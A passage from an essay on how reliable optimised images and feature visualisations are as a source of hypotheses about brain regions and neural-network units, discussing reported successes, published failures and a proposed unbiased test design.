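Four of the ten tests on the first two people were significant. If the images had no effect and the tests were independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 experiments. The method works, but not reliably for every region and person. The face images also worked for people whose data had not contributed to them, so they must reflect something that different brains have in common.

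Shinkle and Lescroart did not compare these images with photographs. Their results show that the face images excited the face region more than synthetic scenes did, but a photograph of a face might have excited it as much or more. Natural images would also have suggested most of the hypotheses, because researchers already knew that these regions respond to faces, bodies and scenes.

Optimised images could be more useful where nobody knows what a region does. In one part of the parietal lobe, the images looked like scenes, which agrees with a separate study that had recently identified a scene-selective area there. Just behind a known scene area, they looked like upright bodies. Shinkle and Lescroart present this as a new observation that needs an experiment. An obvious test would be to show people photographs of bodies and other objects and measure whether those voxels respond more to the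 bodies.

Ponce and colleagues (2019) instead used what Shinkle and Lescroart describe as an evolutionary algorithm working in a closed loop with the brain. The algorithm changes the images in response to the recorded activity, so it requires a great many measurements but not an accurate model of the cell.

Neither approach requires anyone to understand the images. One of the researchers behind the V4 experiment told MIT News, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". That is true for controlling a cell, which only requires one image that produces the intended response. Understanding the cell also means being able to predict its response to other images, and Geirhos and colleagues proved that the most activating image does not guarantee this. The experiments on brains confirm that optimised images can excite real cells and regions, but finding out what viewers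 learn from these images would require a forced-choice task with new photographs.

### Successes without a record of failures

All of these cases come from researchers who decided which results to present. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that not every comparison of classes revealed an effective patch, and that some images from their maps had no effect as patches, but they don't report how many ideas they tried. Ten successful patches in 12 attempts would make the maps an excellent source of hypotheses, while ten in 200 would mean that most ideas drawn from them are wrong. The individual findings stand, because selection cannot easily explain why adding a baseball to a picture of a whale makes the network classify it as a shark. But these cases don't show how far to trust the next idea that an optimised image suggests.

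Researchers have published some failures. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, yet the researchers found no neuron for the city despite their best efforts. They suspect that the information lies in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form that visualising single neurons would not reveal. Goh and colleagues also had trouble making feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models and could not explain why. In a sample of 50 neurons from a smaller model, they judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% range of 64% to 88%. This figure is more informative than a gallery of good examples because the sample includes unclear neurons, but it reflects the researchers' own impressions, not how many of their predictions were right.

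Casper and colleagues observed in 2023 that interpretability tools had identified relatively few previously unknown faults. They blamed this partly on the tools' dependence on datasets, because a dataset can only show how a model handles features the user has already sampled. They hoped synthetic images would help, but noted that people often find such images hard to describe and that real failures often come from unusual natural features or combinations of them.

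The baseball and the typographic attacks are exceptions to this observation, and both fit poorly with the argument about datasets. The activation atlas can only show activations that occur in its sample of photographs, yet researchers used it to find a fault that appears when two familiar things are put together. Researchers identified the Spider-Man neuron from natural exemplars. In both cases, they found the fault by predicting what would happen if they combined ordinary things in a new way, and an image of either kind may prompt such a prediction.

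Recent work on optimised images has produced more hypotheses than tests. Two examples are the possible body area that Shinkle and Lescroart found in 2025 and the diagonal composition that Szokalski and Modrzejewski attributed to feature 9984 in 2026. Even if both predictions turn out to be right, they will be two more successes chosen from an unknown number of attempts.

A better record would start with randomly chosen units. For each unit, one researcher would see only the optimised images and another only natural exemplars, and each would write down a prediction and how to test it. Someone else would then run every test and report all the results. With 50 units, the difference between the two success rates would have a standard error of at most about ten points, so the study could detect an advantage of roughly 20 points or more for either kind of image.
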